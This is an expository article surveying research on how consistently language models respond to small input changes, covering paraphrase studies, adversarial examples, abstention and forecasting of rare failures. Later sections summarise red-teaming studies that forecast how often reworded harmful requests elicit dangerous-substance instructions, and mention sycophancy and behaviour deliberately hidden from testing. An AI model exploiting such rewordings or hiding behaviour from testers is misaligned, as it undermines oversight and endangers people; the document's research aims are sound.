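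Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Is Not Enough*, measured how compressing LLaMA-2-7B to fewer bits affects its regularity. For each token in a text, they computed how quickly the prediction loss changes as the token's vector moves. These gradients rose as the number of bits fell. At 3 bits they were noticeably higher than in the original model, even though compression had hardly increased the loss.

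Xu and colleagues also tested how many of a compressed model's top choices for the next token are sensible. They added each of its top forty choices separately to a text and measured the plausibility of each result with the original model. Plausibility fell faster down the list when the compressed model had fewer bits. A compressed model's first choice can therefore be good even when its other choices are poor, which matters because chat systems often pick at random among the top few.

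Making compression preserve the gradients helped only a little. At 2 bits, it raised LLaMA-2-7B's average score on nine tasks from 46.0% to 46.7%, while the uncompressed model scored 62.0%. Xu and colleagues therefore treat reproducing the model's outputs accurately as the main goal and smoothness as a supplement.

The gradient measure also has weaknesses. The gradient of the loss tends to grow when a model gives the correct token a lower probability, even if its scores don't change more steeply with the input, so part of the rise at 2 bits may reflect worse predictions. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues compared a 16-bit model with one trained to use only three weight values. Their gradients at the token vectors were nearly identical, and the difference appeared only in later layers. Measurements at the input can therefore miss a loss of regularity inside the network. Even so,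 the results are a reason to repeat any regularity tests on the compressed model before relying on them.

### Users change tokens, not vectors

All of these results concern the vectors that represent tokens, but a user can change only the tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 different prompts of 1,000 tokens. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) points out that a finite set of inputs is always bounded, so the lack of a Lipschitz constant for unbounded vectors is not a serious problem in practice. Every model has a finite Lipschitz constant over this set of prompts, but there are far too many pairs of prompts to compute it.

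A certified radius in vector space may not cover any prompt other than the original. If the nearest vector for a different token is 0.5 away, a radius of 0.4 covers only the original prompt. A small edit to the prompt can also be a large change in vector space. Inserting one word near the beginning shifts every later token, so the vectors at most positions change.

A model may be very steep between token vectors without affecting anyone who types a prompt. This steepness can matter to developers who use prompt tuning, which puts learned vectors in front of the text, because those vectors don't have to match any token. For ordinary users, a useful distance has to compare whole prompts by wording or meaning.

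## Does a language model answer alike when only the wording changes?

The simplest distance between two texts is edit distance, the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. Two examples from *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) illustrate why it is a poor guide to meaning. Adding one word to "Is the ground wet?" gives "Is the ground not wet?", and the right answer changes from yes to no. Turning "Is it true that cats are mammals?" into "Based on established facts, is the statement 'cats are mammals' accurate?" takes eight edits, and the right answer stays the same. Under edit distance, a correct model is therefore about as irregular as a function of text can be, since a single edit can reverse its answer when eight edits may leave it unchanged.

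The right distance between two sentences also depends on the task. *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares "I am happy" with "I am sad". A program that identifies sentence structure should treat the two alike, but one that detects emotions should not.

Embedding distance is meant to measure how much texts differ in meaning. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, trained so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Researchers usually report cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that language models' answers to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. Pairs of answers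 that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt had a median of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. A high similarity can therefore come largely from a shared topic and format.

Most tests of language models instead use paraphrase sets, which are groups of prompts that ask the same thing in different words. This treats all the prompts in a set as being at distance zero from each other, so a regular model has to answer them identically. The method doesn't measure degrees of difference between prompts, so its results can't be used to predict the answer to a slightly different question. Someone also has to decide which prompts ask the same thing, and errors in that decision look like errors by the model.

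### Knowledge continuity

Sun and colleagues avoid choosing a distance between texts. Their measure, knowledge continuity, uses the vectors that a model computes in one of its own hidden layers. It compares the distance between two examples in that layer with the difference in the model's loss, a number for how wrong an output is. For an example x and a layer k,

volatility of x = average, over other examples x′, of |loss at x − loss at x′| / dₖ(x, x′)

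where dₖ is the distance between the two vectors in layer k. A model is knowledge continuous at level ε if its average volatility over the data is below ε.

Suppose the loss at x is 0.2, and three other examples have losses of 0.3, 0.2 and 2.2 at distances of 1, 2 and 4. Dividing each difference in loss by the distance gives ratios of 0.1, 0 and 0.5, so the volatility of x, their mean, is 0.2. If the example with a loss of 2.2 were 0.5 away, its ratio would be 4 and the volatility would be about 1.37. High volatility means the model does well on one example and badly on another that it represents as similar.

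The ratio resembles the one in the Lipschitz condition, but knowledge continuity uses its average instead of its maximum. Sun and colleagues proved that a low average limits the probability that a small change in the layer's vectors causes a large change in loss. They consider it an advantage to ignore unusual inputs, since a random string of characters has no correct sentiment, but an attacker may search among those inputs.

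Knowledge continuity can also miss inconsistent answers to paraphrases. If a model represents two paraphrases as far apart and gets only one of them right, the large distance keeps the ratio small. Multiplying every vector in the layer by ten, and dividing by ten in the next layer, cuts the volatility to a tenth without changing any answer. Giving the model paraphrases and comparing its answers is a more direct test.

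### Thirteen models on reworded questions

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, did this with 13 models and four sets of questions. They used 1,129 short factual questions from SimpleQA, 511 questions from TruthfulQA that invite common misconceptions, 989 school maths problems from GSM8K, and 152 harder maths problems from MATH-500.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following prompts to either change the structure, such as by reordering the clauses, or use a particular tone, such as formal or casual. A filter removed any paraphrase if the words it shared with the original made up at least 80% of the shorter of the two. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information as the original. Finally, a smaller model checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Five people reviewed about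 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the question set.

The 13 tested models used deterministic decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so differences between answers shouldn't come from random sampling. For the factual questions, a panel of four of these models labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

To illustrate the metrics, suppose a model answers four questions, each in its original wording and in four paraphrases.

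| Question | Original | Four paraphrases | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right, right, right, right | right |
| 2 | right | wrong, wrong, wrong, right | wrong |
| 3 | wrong | right, right, right, right | right |
| 4 | wrong | wrong, wrong, wrong, not attempted | wrong |

The next table gives the value of each metric for these answers.

| Metric | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
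| Original accuracy | original wordings answered correctly | 50% |
| Average accuracy | correct answers over all wordings, averaged over questions | 55% |
| Majority accuracy | questions whose most common result is right | 50% |
| Mismatch rate | questions where the original result differs from the most common one | 50% |
| Conflict rate | questions with at least two different results | 75% |
| Best-case accuracy | questions answered correctly in at least one wording | 75% |
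| Strict accuracy | questions answered correctly in every wording | 25% |
| Pairwise disagreement | chance that two wordings, drawn independently with repeats allowed, give different results | 28% |

The result changed on half of the questions, but original and majority accuracy are both 50% because question 2 went from right to wrong and question 3 went from wrong to right.

In the real tests, too, average accuracy usually differed from original accuracy by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3, but individual answers changed much more often.

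| Model and questions | Original accuracy | Average accuracy | Mismatch rate | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2% | 61.3% | 13.7% | 25.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B, GSM8K | 94.2% | 88.9% | 4.1% | 16.5% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 18.3% | 23.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, GSM8K | 62.7% | 58.3% | 17.7% | 47.6% |

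On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1's original answer was right but its majority result wrong for 4.4% of the questions, while for 3.2% the original answer was not right but the majority result was. Majority accuracy was therefore only 1.2 points lower than the original accuracy. Faghih and colleagues point out that changes in both directions are hard to explain by memorisation alone, since a model that had memorised the published questions should mostly lose accuracy when the wording changes.

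The highest conflict rate in the main results, 47.6% in the last row, may be too low. Maths answers are either right or wrong, so a set contains a conflict exactly when some but not all of its answers are right. Qwen-3 0.6B was right at least once on 87.1% of the GSM8K questions and right every time on 22.2%, which would leave 64.9% in conflict. But another table lists the strict accuracy for the same model and questions as 46.1%, so the tables either use different definitions or contain errors.

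Errors in the paraphrases have the opposite effect, making models look less consistent than they are. On GSM8K, human reviewers disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of pairs. If all of those were bad paraphrases and they were spread evenly, nearly half of the sets with eight paraphrases would contain at least one. Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed near 12.7% for GPT-3.5. Bad paraphrases therefore probably caused a good part of the small mismatch on maths in the more accurate models, but they did not cause most of the instability in the weaker ones.

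### When wording matters most

Question difficulty explains much of the variation. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate was 13.9% on SimpleQA, where its original accuracy was 38%, and only 3% to 5% on the two maths sets, where its accuracy was 94%. A likely reason is that hard questions more often leave two answers nearly tied, which is the only case where a slight shift in the scores changes the result.

A model can also be stable because it declines to answer most questions. LLaMA-3.1 8B declined 96% of the SimpleQA questions and had a mismatch rate of 2.6%. Qwen-3 1.7B answered about 1% of them correctly and had a mismatch rate of 21.8%, so nearly all of its changes were between giving a wrong answer and declining. These changes don't affect accuracy, but they matter to a user who might believe the wrong answer.

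Larger Qwen-3 models were generally more consistent. Reasoning at length before answering also helped on some tasks. With reasoning, Qwen-3 8B's mismatch rate fell from 15.7% to 8.0% on TruthfulQA and from 8.4% to 2.2% on MATH-500, but rose from 16.3% to 20.2% on SimpleQA. Reasoning can correct a mistake in a calculation but may not help much in recalling an obscure fact.

### Tests of newer models

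None of the 13 models is current. They include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Llama-3 models, and the smallest Qwen-3 models had the highest mismatch rates. The rates therefore can't be applied to today's leading systems without new tests.

Gu and Chen tested somewhat newer models in April 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They wrote 350 logic questions and four reformulations of each. Changes in phrasing, such as switching to the passive voice, had little effect. Depending on the model, both answers were correct for 94% to 99.7% of such pairs. Logical rewriting caused more errors. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 60.3% of them.

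GPT-5.4-mini had the most trouble with the contrapositive, which replaces "if it rains, the ground is wet" with "if the ground is not wet, it isn't raining". It answered both versions correctly in 72.4% of cases. The two statements are logically equivalent, but using the second takes an extra step of reasoning, so these failures are better evidence of reasoning errors than of sensitivity to wording.

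More reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini, which then got all five versions right for 85.4% of the questions. GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% because losses on questions about "all" and "some" offset its gains on repeated negations. On the "all" and "some" questions, it answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250, compared with five times without the extra reasoning. All 119 of those answers were wrong. The questions were easy in their original form, so the results don't show how stable the newer models are on difficult ones.

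*Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge which work tasks are exposed to automation. Three reworded versions of the instructions produced the original yes-or-no label for 84% to 89% of 1,000 tasks. On a graded scale of exposure, 96% to 98% of the tasks stayed within one level of the original. Apparently, small shifts on the scale were enough to change the yes-or-no label for many tasks.

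*AlienBench* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash invent a being from another planet. It scored how far each answer departed from familiar forms of life and averaged ten answers per model for each of five alternative wordings. One wording, which began with "Picture an organism", raised Claude's average from 4.26 to 6.57, GPT-6 Luna's from 2.16 to 3.43 and Gemini's from 3.20 to 5.40. Claude scored higher than Gemini with the original wording but lower with three of the five alternatives. Averages of ten answers are noisy, but a rise in all three models is unlikely to be chance. The wordings may not have set quite the same task, though, because "organism" may suggest plants and microbes in a way that "creature", used in another version, doesn't.

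### Why other studies found stability

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, reported stable behaviour in a test of hypothetical dilemmas. In each dilemma, the model must choose whether to attend first to a person or animal at little risk or to an object about to be damaged. In one case, steady rain is falling on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 such prompts, and two other models checked that the rewrites kept the same facts and the same options in the same order. Li and colleagues gave the 262 rewrites that passed to four models, four times each.

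| Model | Living subject first, original | Living subject first, reworded | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −6.3 to +0.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | −4.8 to +9.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −5.6 to +3.8 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −22.3 to +9.8 |

Every interval includes zero, so they detected no reliable change. For Jev, a model that returns a choice instead of text, the interval is wide enough to include a fall of 22 points. The results are also averages over all 262 prompts, so they would stay the same if rewording made a model switch to the dog in thirty prompts and to the watercolour in thirty others. They are compatible with the tests by Faghih and colleagues, in which average accuracy was also fairly stable.

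*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four medical models that answer questions about images of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions caused no detectable change in accuracy, but 8% to 23% of the answers changed.

Average accuracy isn't always stable either. Faghih and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Melanie Sclar and others in which trivial formatting changes that kept the meaning the same changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. In the medical study, adding one line that gave Qwen3-VL a persona changed its accuracy significantly.

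*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used embeddings to measure the similarity of open-ended answers, such as metaphors and slogans. Across 42 models, average similarity was 0.82 for answers to the same prompt and 0.78 for answers to different paraphrases of it. This drop is very small compared with the drop to 0.11 for unrelated prompts. It is roughly a third of the drop to 0.71, which is about the score Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers that give different ideas in response to the same prompt. The second comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and prompts.

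Embedding similarity is a weak test of whether two factual answers agree, since "the ground is wet" and "the ground is not wet" share a topic, a format and most of their words. Open-ended answers can also be alike because a model gives one answer far more often than others. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river.

### Wording or chance?

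Chat systems usually pick tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt can therefore get different answers, so a change in the answer after rewording may be due to chance rather than the new wording.

Suppose a model chooses the watercolour with probability 0.8 under either of two wordings. If we run each wording once, the two choices differ 32% of the time, although the wording has no effect. If the second wording lowers the probability to 0.6, they differ 44% of the time. We can detect this effect only by comparing that rate with how often the choices differ between repeated runs of one wording.

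Models often give different answers when the same prompt is run more than once. With no extra reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro changed its choice at least once in four runs on 35% of the original dilemmas. MiniMax M3 did so on 75% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 8%. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) asked models to answer survey questions as a described person would, and ran each prompt ten times at a low temperature of 0.2. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on another.

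Deterministic decoding removes the random choice but can exaggerate small effects of wording. If one wording gives an answer a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.49, the most probable answer can change even though the probabilities barely differ. A high mismatch rate therefore doesn't imply that the probabilities are irregular. Hosted models can also give different answers to identical prompts at temperature zero, because small rounding differences between runs sometimes change the top token. Faghih and colleagues don't report repeat runs of identical prompts, which would measure this effect.

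The most informative test would run every wording many times and compare the estimated probabilities. Li and colleagues had four runs per wording, which is enough to estimate an average over hundreds of prompts but not the probability for a single prompt. If the true probability of an answer is 0.8, four runs all agree only about 41% of the time.

### Training for consistency

Having a model paraphrase a question before answering it may make its answers more consistent, but Faghih and colleagues tested only whether this makes them more accurate. When asked to write several paraphrases first, six of seven models answered more SimpleQA questions correctly, mostly because they attempted more of them. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its incorrect ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose by 2.4 points with almost no increase in incorrect ones.

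Training can change the model itself. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, developed a method that needs no correct answers. It gives the model several versions of each question and takes the answer that more than half of them produce. If there is one, training raises the probability of that answer under every version:

loss = average over all versions of −log(probability of the majority answer)

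Another term pulls the versions that disagree with the majority, or agree with little confidence, toward the average prediction of the majority's most confident versions. Questions without a majority have no effect on training.

On 11 sets of classification questions, agreement between versions rose by 11.6% on average, and F1, a measure of accuracy, rose by 8.9%. An earlier method, which pulled all versions toward one another regardless of confidence, slightly reduced agreement in the same comparison. Models trained on one set of questions and tested on another became more consistent in 64 of 80 combinations. Models trained on only 5 or 10 prompt formats also became more consistent on formats they hadn't seen.

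The method depends on the majority answer being right. In the four-question example above, it would teach the model to answer question 3 correctly and question 2 wrongly in every wording. It can therefore make an error that occurred in only some wordings occur in all of them. The average gain in F1 suggests that the majority answer was right more often than not on these tasks.

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should make consistency a general goal of training. They propose scoring groups of related answers together and adding that score to the usual training objective. The usual objective is still needed because a model could be perfectly consistent by giving the same answer to every prompt. Their framework also covers changes that should alter the answer, such as adding "not", so that a model learns to respond to them correctly.

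Pres and colleagues' main example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user appears to believe. A sycophantic model gives different answers to the same question when users state different opinions. Training for consistency should therefore reduce sycophancy, but Pres and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which such training increased it in models built to study sycophancy. Consistency training may therefore need a separate check on what the model has become consistent about.

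### Small changes over many steps

An AI agent works in steps, and what it writes at one step becomes part of its input at the next, so a small difference can grow. If each step multiplies a difference by at most K, then n steps multiply it by at most Kⁿ, as with layers in the product bound. With K = 1.1, a difference can grow to at most about 13,800 times its original size after 100 steps. With K = 0.9, it shrinks to less than 0.00003 of its original size over the same number of steps.

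For text, it is more natural to count decisions. Suppose an agent makes 50 decisions, and rewording the task has an independent 3% chance of changing each one. All 50 stay the same only 22% of the time. The paraphrase studies above test single answers, so they don't show how often rewording changes an agent's decisions over a long task. The calculation also becomes unreliable after the first changed decision, because the inputs to the original and reworded runs then differ in content as well as wording. An agent that tests its work may still reach the same result by a different route, but one that deletes the wrong file may not recover.

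Li and colleagues tested how a single sentence affects the rest of a response. They stopped models partway through their written reasoning about a dilemma, inserted a sentence, and let them continue. Qwen3.5-27B put the person or animal first in 57% of cases after a neutral sentence, 86% after a sentence of the same length stating that living beings take priority over property, and 52% after a reminder of the physical facts.

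They also edited rules that the models had written about such priorities. Replacing the rule with a neutral sentence lowered the share from 83% to 68% in Qwen3.5-27B, but paraphrasing it caused no similar drop. The later choice thus depended more on the rule's meaning than on its wording. If agents behave the same way over longer runs, a reworded task may make little difference until it leads the agent to write down a different plan.

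## Can a model be regular near every tested input and still be unsafe?

A model can pass every test described so far, with answers that hardly change anywhere near the tested inputs, and still be wrong. It may be wrong throughout a neighbourhood, which testers who know the right answers will notice. They are less likely to notice a model that is right at every tested input but keeps its answer when a small edit to the input changes the correct answer.

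### Small changes that alter the right answer

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues call such an edited input an invariance-based adversarial example, the reverse of the usual kind. In one case, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but models that are too insensitive still classify it as a 3.

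To make these pictures automatically, they took an MNIST test image, searched slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits for the closest match, and altered the test image to resemble it. They also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled samples of the results. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones.

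A proof guarantees that, for 87% of the MNIST test images, one network gives the correct label and keeps it under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatic images, this network kept the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it covers changes large enough to change which digit a person sees. A black pixel can rise from 0 to 0.4 and a white pixel can fall from 1 to 0.6, which leaves a fifth of the original contrast.

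Certifying a smaller radius does not fully solve the problem. The certified radii for photographs are usually far too small to reach a picture with a different right answer, but Tramèr and colleagues found that even training against changes below 0.1 made networks worse than an ordinary network on images altered to have a different right answer. No single radius can separate harmless changes from harmful ones, either. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a change of 19 in Euclidean distance, yet random noise of the same size is invisible.

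A better distance would solve the problem, but finding one is as hard as the original task. If every input were closer to all inputs with the same right answer than to any input with a different answer, we could classify everything correctly with one labelled example per class, by choosing the label of the nearest example.

Training on rotated and shifted images helps somewhat, because it discourages a network from relying on features such as the number of bright pixels, which predicts an 8 in MNIST but doesn't make an image an 8. But networks trained this way against large changes still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did. For language models, a practical response is to test with both paraphrases that preserve the right answer and minimal edits that reverse it.

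### Tasks that need sharp boundaries

An assistant should help with "How do I reset my password?" but, without more context, probably not with "How do I reset her password?" The probability of helping should therefore be near 1 for the first request and near 0 for the second. If each replaced word counts as a distance of 1, the Lipschitz constant has to be close to 1, so we can infer almost nothing about the response to one request from testing the other. With a constant of 0.5, the two probabilities could differ by at most 0.5, so a model that erred equally on both requests would help with the first at most 75% of the time and with the second at least 25% of the time.

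A steep function can still be hard to attack. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) shows this for classifiers that may decline to answer. A network's features are the vector it computes just before its final answer. In the paper's simplest case, a tiny change to the input can move the features any distance, but only along a line in a random direction.

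A classifier that always answers is vulnerable to this attack. It divides a huge ball in feature space, centred on the data, among its labels, so at least one label gets no more than half of the volume. If an attacker starts from an example with that label and picks a random point in the ball, the attack succeeds when the point has a different label, which happens with a probability of nearly 1/2 or more. This holds for almost every example of that class, however well separated the classes are.

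Now suppose the classifier returns the label of the nearest training example if that example lies within a distance τ, and otherwise answers "don't know". The attacker has to hit a ball of radius τ around a training example of another class. If that example is at distance r, the chance that a random line hits the ball shrinks roughly as (τ/r)^(n−1), where n is the number of features. With 512 features and 50,000 such balls at r = 2τ, the chance of hitting any of them is below one in 10^150.

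Real classes are not so well separated. Balcan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 512 features.

| Classifier | Error, unchanged images | Error under attack | "Don't know", unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 5.6% | 100% | 0% |
| May abstain | 5.7% | 33.4% | 0% |
| May abstain, with training examples near another class removed | 4.1% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The last row shows a large improvement with few refusals, but real attackers can often choose the direction of the change. The theorem also assumes that the attacker's change doesn't alter the right answer, and the two password requests have different right answers. If the network gives them nearly the same features, the abstaining classifier will treat them alike. Balcan and colleagues showed that a steep network can be safe from one kind of attack, but not how to train it to recognize when changing one word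 changes the right answer. Abstaining is still useful in the password case because the assistant can ask whose account it is.

### The same on the training data, different elsewhere

Checks near the tested inputs say little about inputs far away. Take the functions

f(x) = x and g(x) = x − 2 · ReLU(x − 1)

The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = min(x, 2 − x) both have a Lipschitz constant of 1. They are identical for every x up to 1, so no test on inputs in that range can distinguish them, but at x = 3, f returns 3 and g returns −1.

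Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that training leaves the same ambiguity in neural networks. Many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, but some of them solve the task differently and so behave differently in new situations. They conclude that testing alone can't provide enough assurance for widely used general systems, and that researchers need to understand how training data shape a network's internal structure.

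They also describe how learning could favour the wrong solution even when the intended one fits the data better. In a Bayesian theory of learning, each solution has a cost of approximately

n · loss + λ · log n

where n is the number of examples and λ measures the solution's complexity. The theory favours the solution with the lowest cost. Suppose the intended solution has a loss that is lower by 0.001, but a λ that is higher by 10. The simpler, less accurate solution then has the lower cost until n reaches about 117,000. Whether ordinary training follows the same preference is a hypothesis, because the theorem is about Bayesian inference.

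One reply is that networks may not differ as much as they could. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues themselves cite evidence that learned algorithms reflect the world more than the particular network, as well as a study that suggests the opposite. Another reply is that developers can test the distant regions too. This works for a new language or a new group of customers, but not for situations that nobody thought of or behaviour that has been deliberately hidden from testing.

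### Rare inputs that matter most

A failure that occurs once per million queries will probably not show up in a few thousand tests, but it will happen about a thousand times in a billion queries. High test scores can also hide differences between models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models with accuracies above 99.9%.

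Several methods try to estimate how often rare failures occur without running millions of tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods by estimating how often small transformers produce a particular token when the prompt is drawn at random from a specified distribution. They used 4.3 billion samples to measure true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, then gave each method 65,536 runs to estimate them.

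Importance sampling draws prompts from a distribution in which the output is more common, then corrects for the difference from the original distribution. If the output appears for 10% of the sampled prompts, and each of those prompts is 100,000 times less likely under the original distribution, the output's estimated probability under the original distribution is one in a million. The method works only if some of the sampled prompts trigger the output.

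A second method avoids that search. It splits the vector from which the model computes its scores into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real vectors into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It assumes that the two parts are independent instead of assuming regularity between neighbours. But uncorrelated parts can still be dependent, which can make the estimate wrong. Suppose the output requires an unusual value in both parts, and each value occurs once in 1,000 runs. The method would estimate the output's probability as one in a million, but if the two values always occur together, the true probability is one in 1,000.

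Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests. Wu and Hilton still want methods that don't rely on search, because some triggers are practically impossible to find. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often gives an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, while assuming independence tends to give estimates that are too high. In a safety audit, overestimating may be better than underestimating. Both studies used small models and looked at single tokens, which a developer could filter out.

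Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call the chance that an answer to a query shows a certain behaviour the query's elicitation probability, p. They convert p to a score ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that for high scores

log(share of queries with a score above ψ) = a · ψ + b

This straight line in the tail is the regularity the forecast relies on. If we write the highest probability as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor. In the invented example below, testers measure the first two rows, which give a factor of 2/3, and forecast the rest.

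| Queries | Highest elicitation probability expected |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^−1.19, or about 1 in 15 |

The actual method fits the line to the ten highest scores. Jones and colleagues tested it on attempts to get instructions for making dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for forecasts from a normal distribution fitted to all the scores.

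The highest probabilities of harm across a set of inputs can be predictable even when a model's response to one input is a poor guide to its response to a similar one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability of a harmful answer for 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Rewording a request could change this probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's probability was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand with the worst rewording. Yet the probabilities for a random 30% of the rewordings accurately predicted the highest probabilities among the other 70%. Nearly every original request must have had rewordings in both groups, though, so this doesn't show that such forecasts work for new kinds of request.

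The straight line can also be wrong. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that it suits an exponential tail but not, for example, a normal or bounded one. The paper also notes that a forecast may be far too low if the tests miss a whole kind of task. The measured scores would not reveal the missing kind, just as they would not reveal the spike between samples.

All of these estimates also depend on the distribution of queries. Jones and colleagues assumed that queries in deployment have the same distribution as the test queries. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long answers, and found that the results varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. They warn against reading their figures as deployment rates. Such forecasts can help a developer anticipate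 a failure, but a low forecast is weak evidence of safety when users or attackers change what they ask.

### Should adversarial examples worry alignment researchers?

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, considers what adversarial examples mean for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. It revisits a 2018 disagreement between Paul Christiano and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in a learned function, meaning inputs that look typical but make it fail, and doubted that any realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano thought adversarial training would probably work with enough data and large enough networks.

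The essay leans toward Christiano's view, mainly because of an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They adversarially trained image classifiers and then looked for changes to pictures that altered the classifiers' answers. The changes were up to 30 in Euclidean distance, while two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart. These changes also altered the answers of people who saw the pictures briefly, but random changes of the same size had no effect. Adversarial training had apparently moved the classifiers' boundaries closer to people's.

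The essay also describes a less encouraging experiment, in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 1.3. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, but its boundary was in the wrong place along most axes, so it would still misclassify some points on the spheres.

One commenter objected that adversarial training treats only the symptoms of a model's underlying problem. The method requires a list of the changes an attacker may make and the right answer for each altered input. For photographs, developers assume that every picture within a certain distance of the original has the same label, but nobody has a similar rule for judging whether a plan is good. In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, this assumption failed even for handwritten digits, which supports the objection.

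Another commenter doubted that most real categories have smooth boundaries, because a tiny change to a business plan can decide whether the business makes a profit. The reply was that a boundary can be learnable without being smooth, and that the danger is a network's errors on artificial plans. That is true, but an irregular boundary generally takes more examples to learn, so the doubt still matters in practice.

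The severity of the problem depends largely on how people use the model. The essay warns against using a function that is right on almost all natural inputs to guide an enormous search. Suppose a model rates plans and wrongly gives its top rating to one plan in a billion. Someone who submits 1,000 ordinary plans has about a one-in-a-million chance of including such a plan, but a system that searches ten billion plans for the highest rating is almost certain to find at least one. The results with photographs suggest that training can remove many such errors when people can recognise the right answer, but they provide little evidence about plans that people can't judge.
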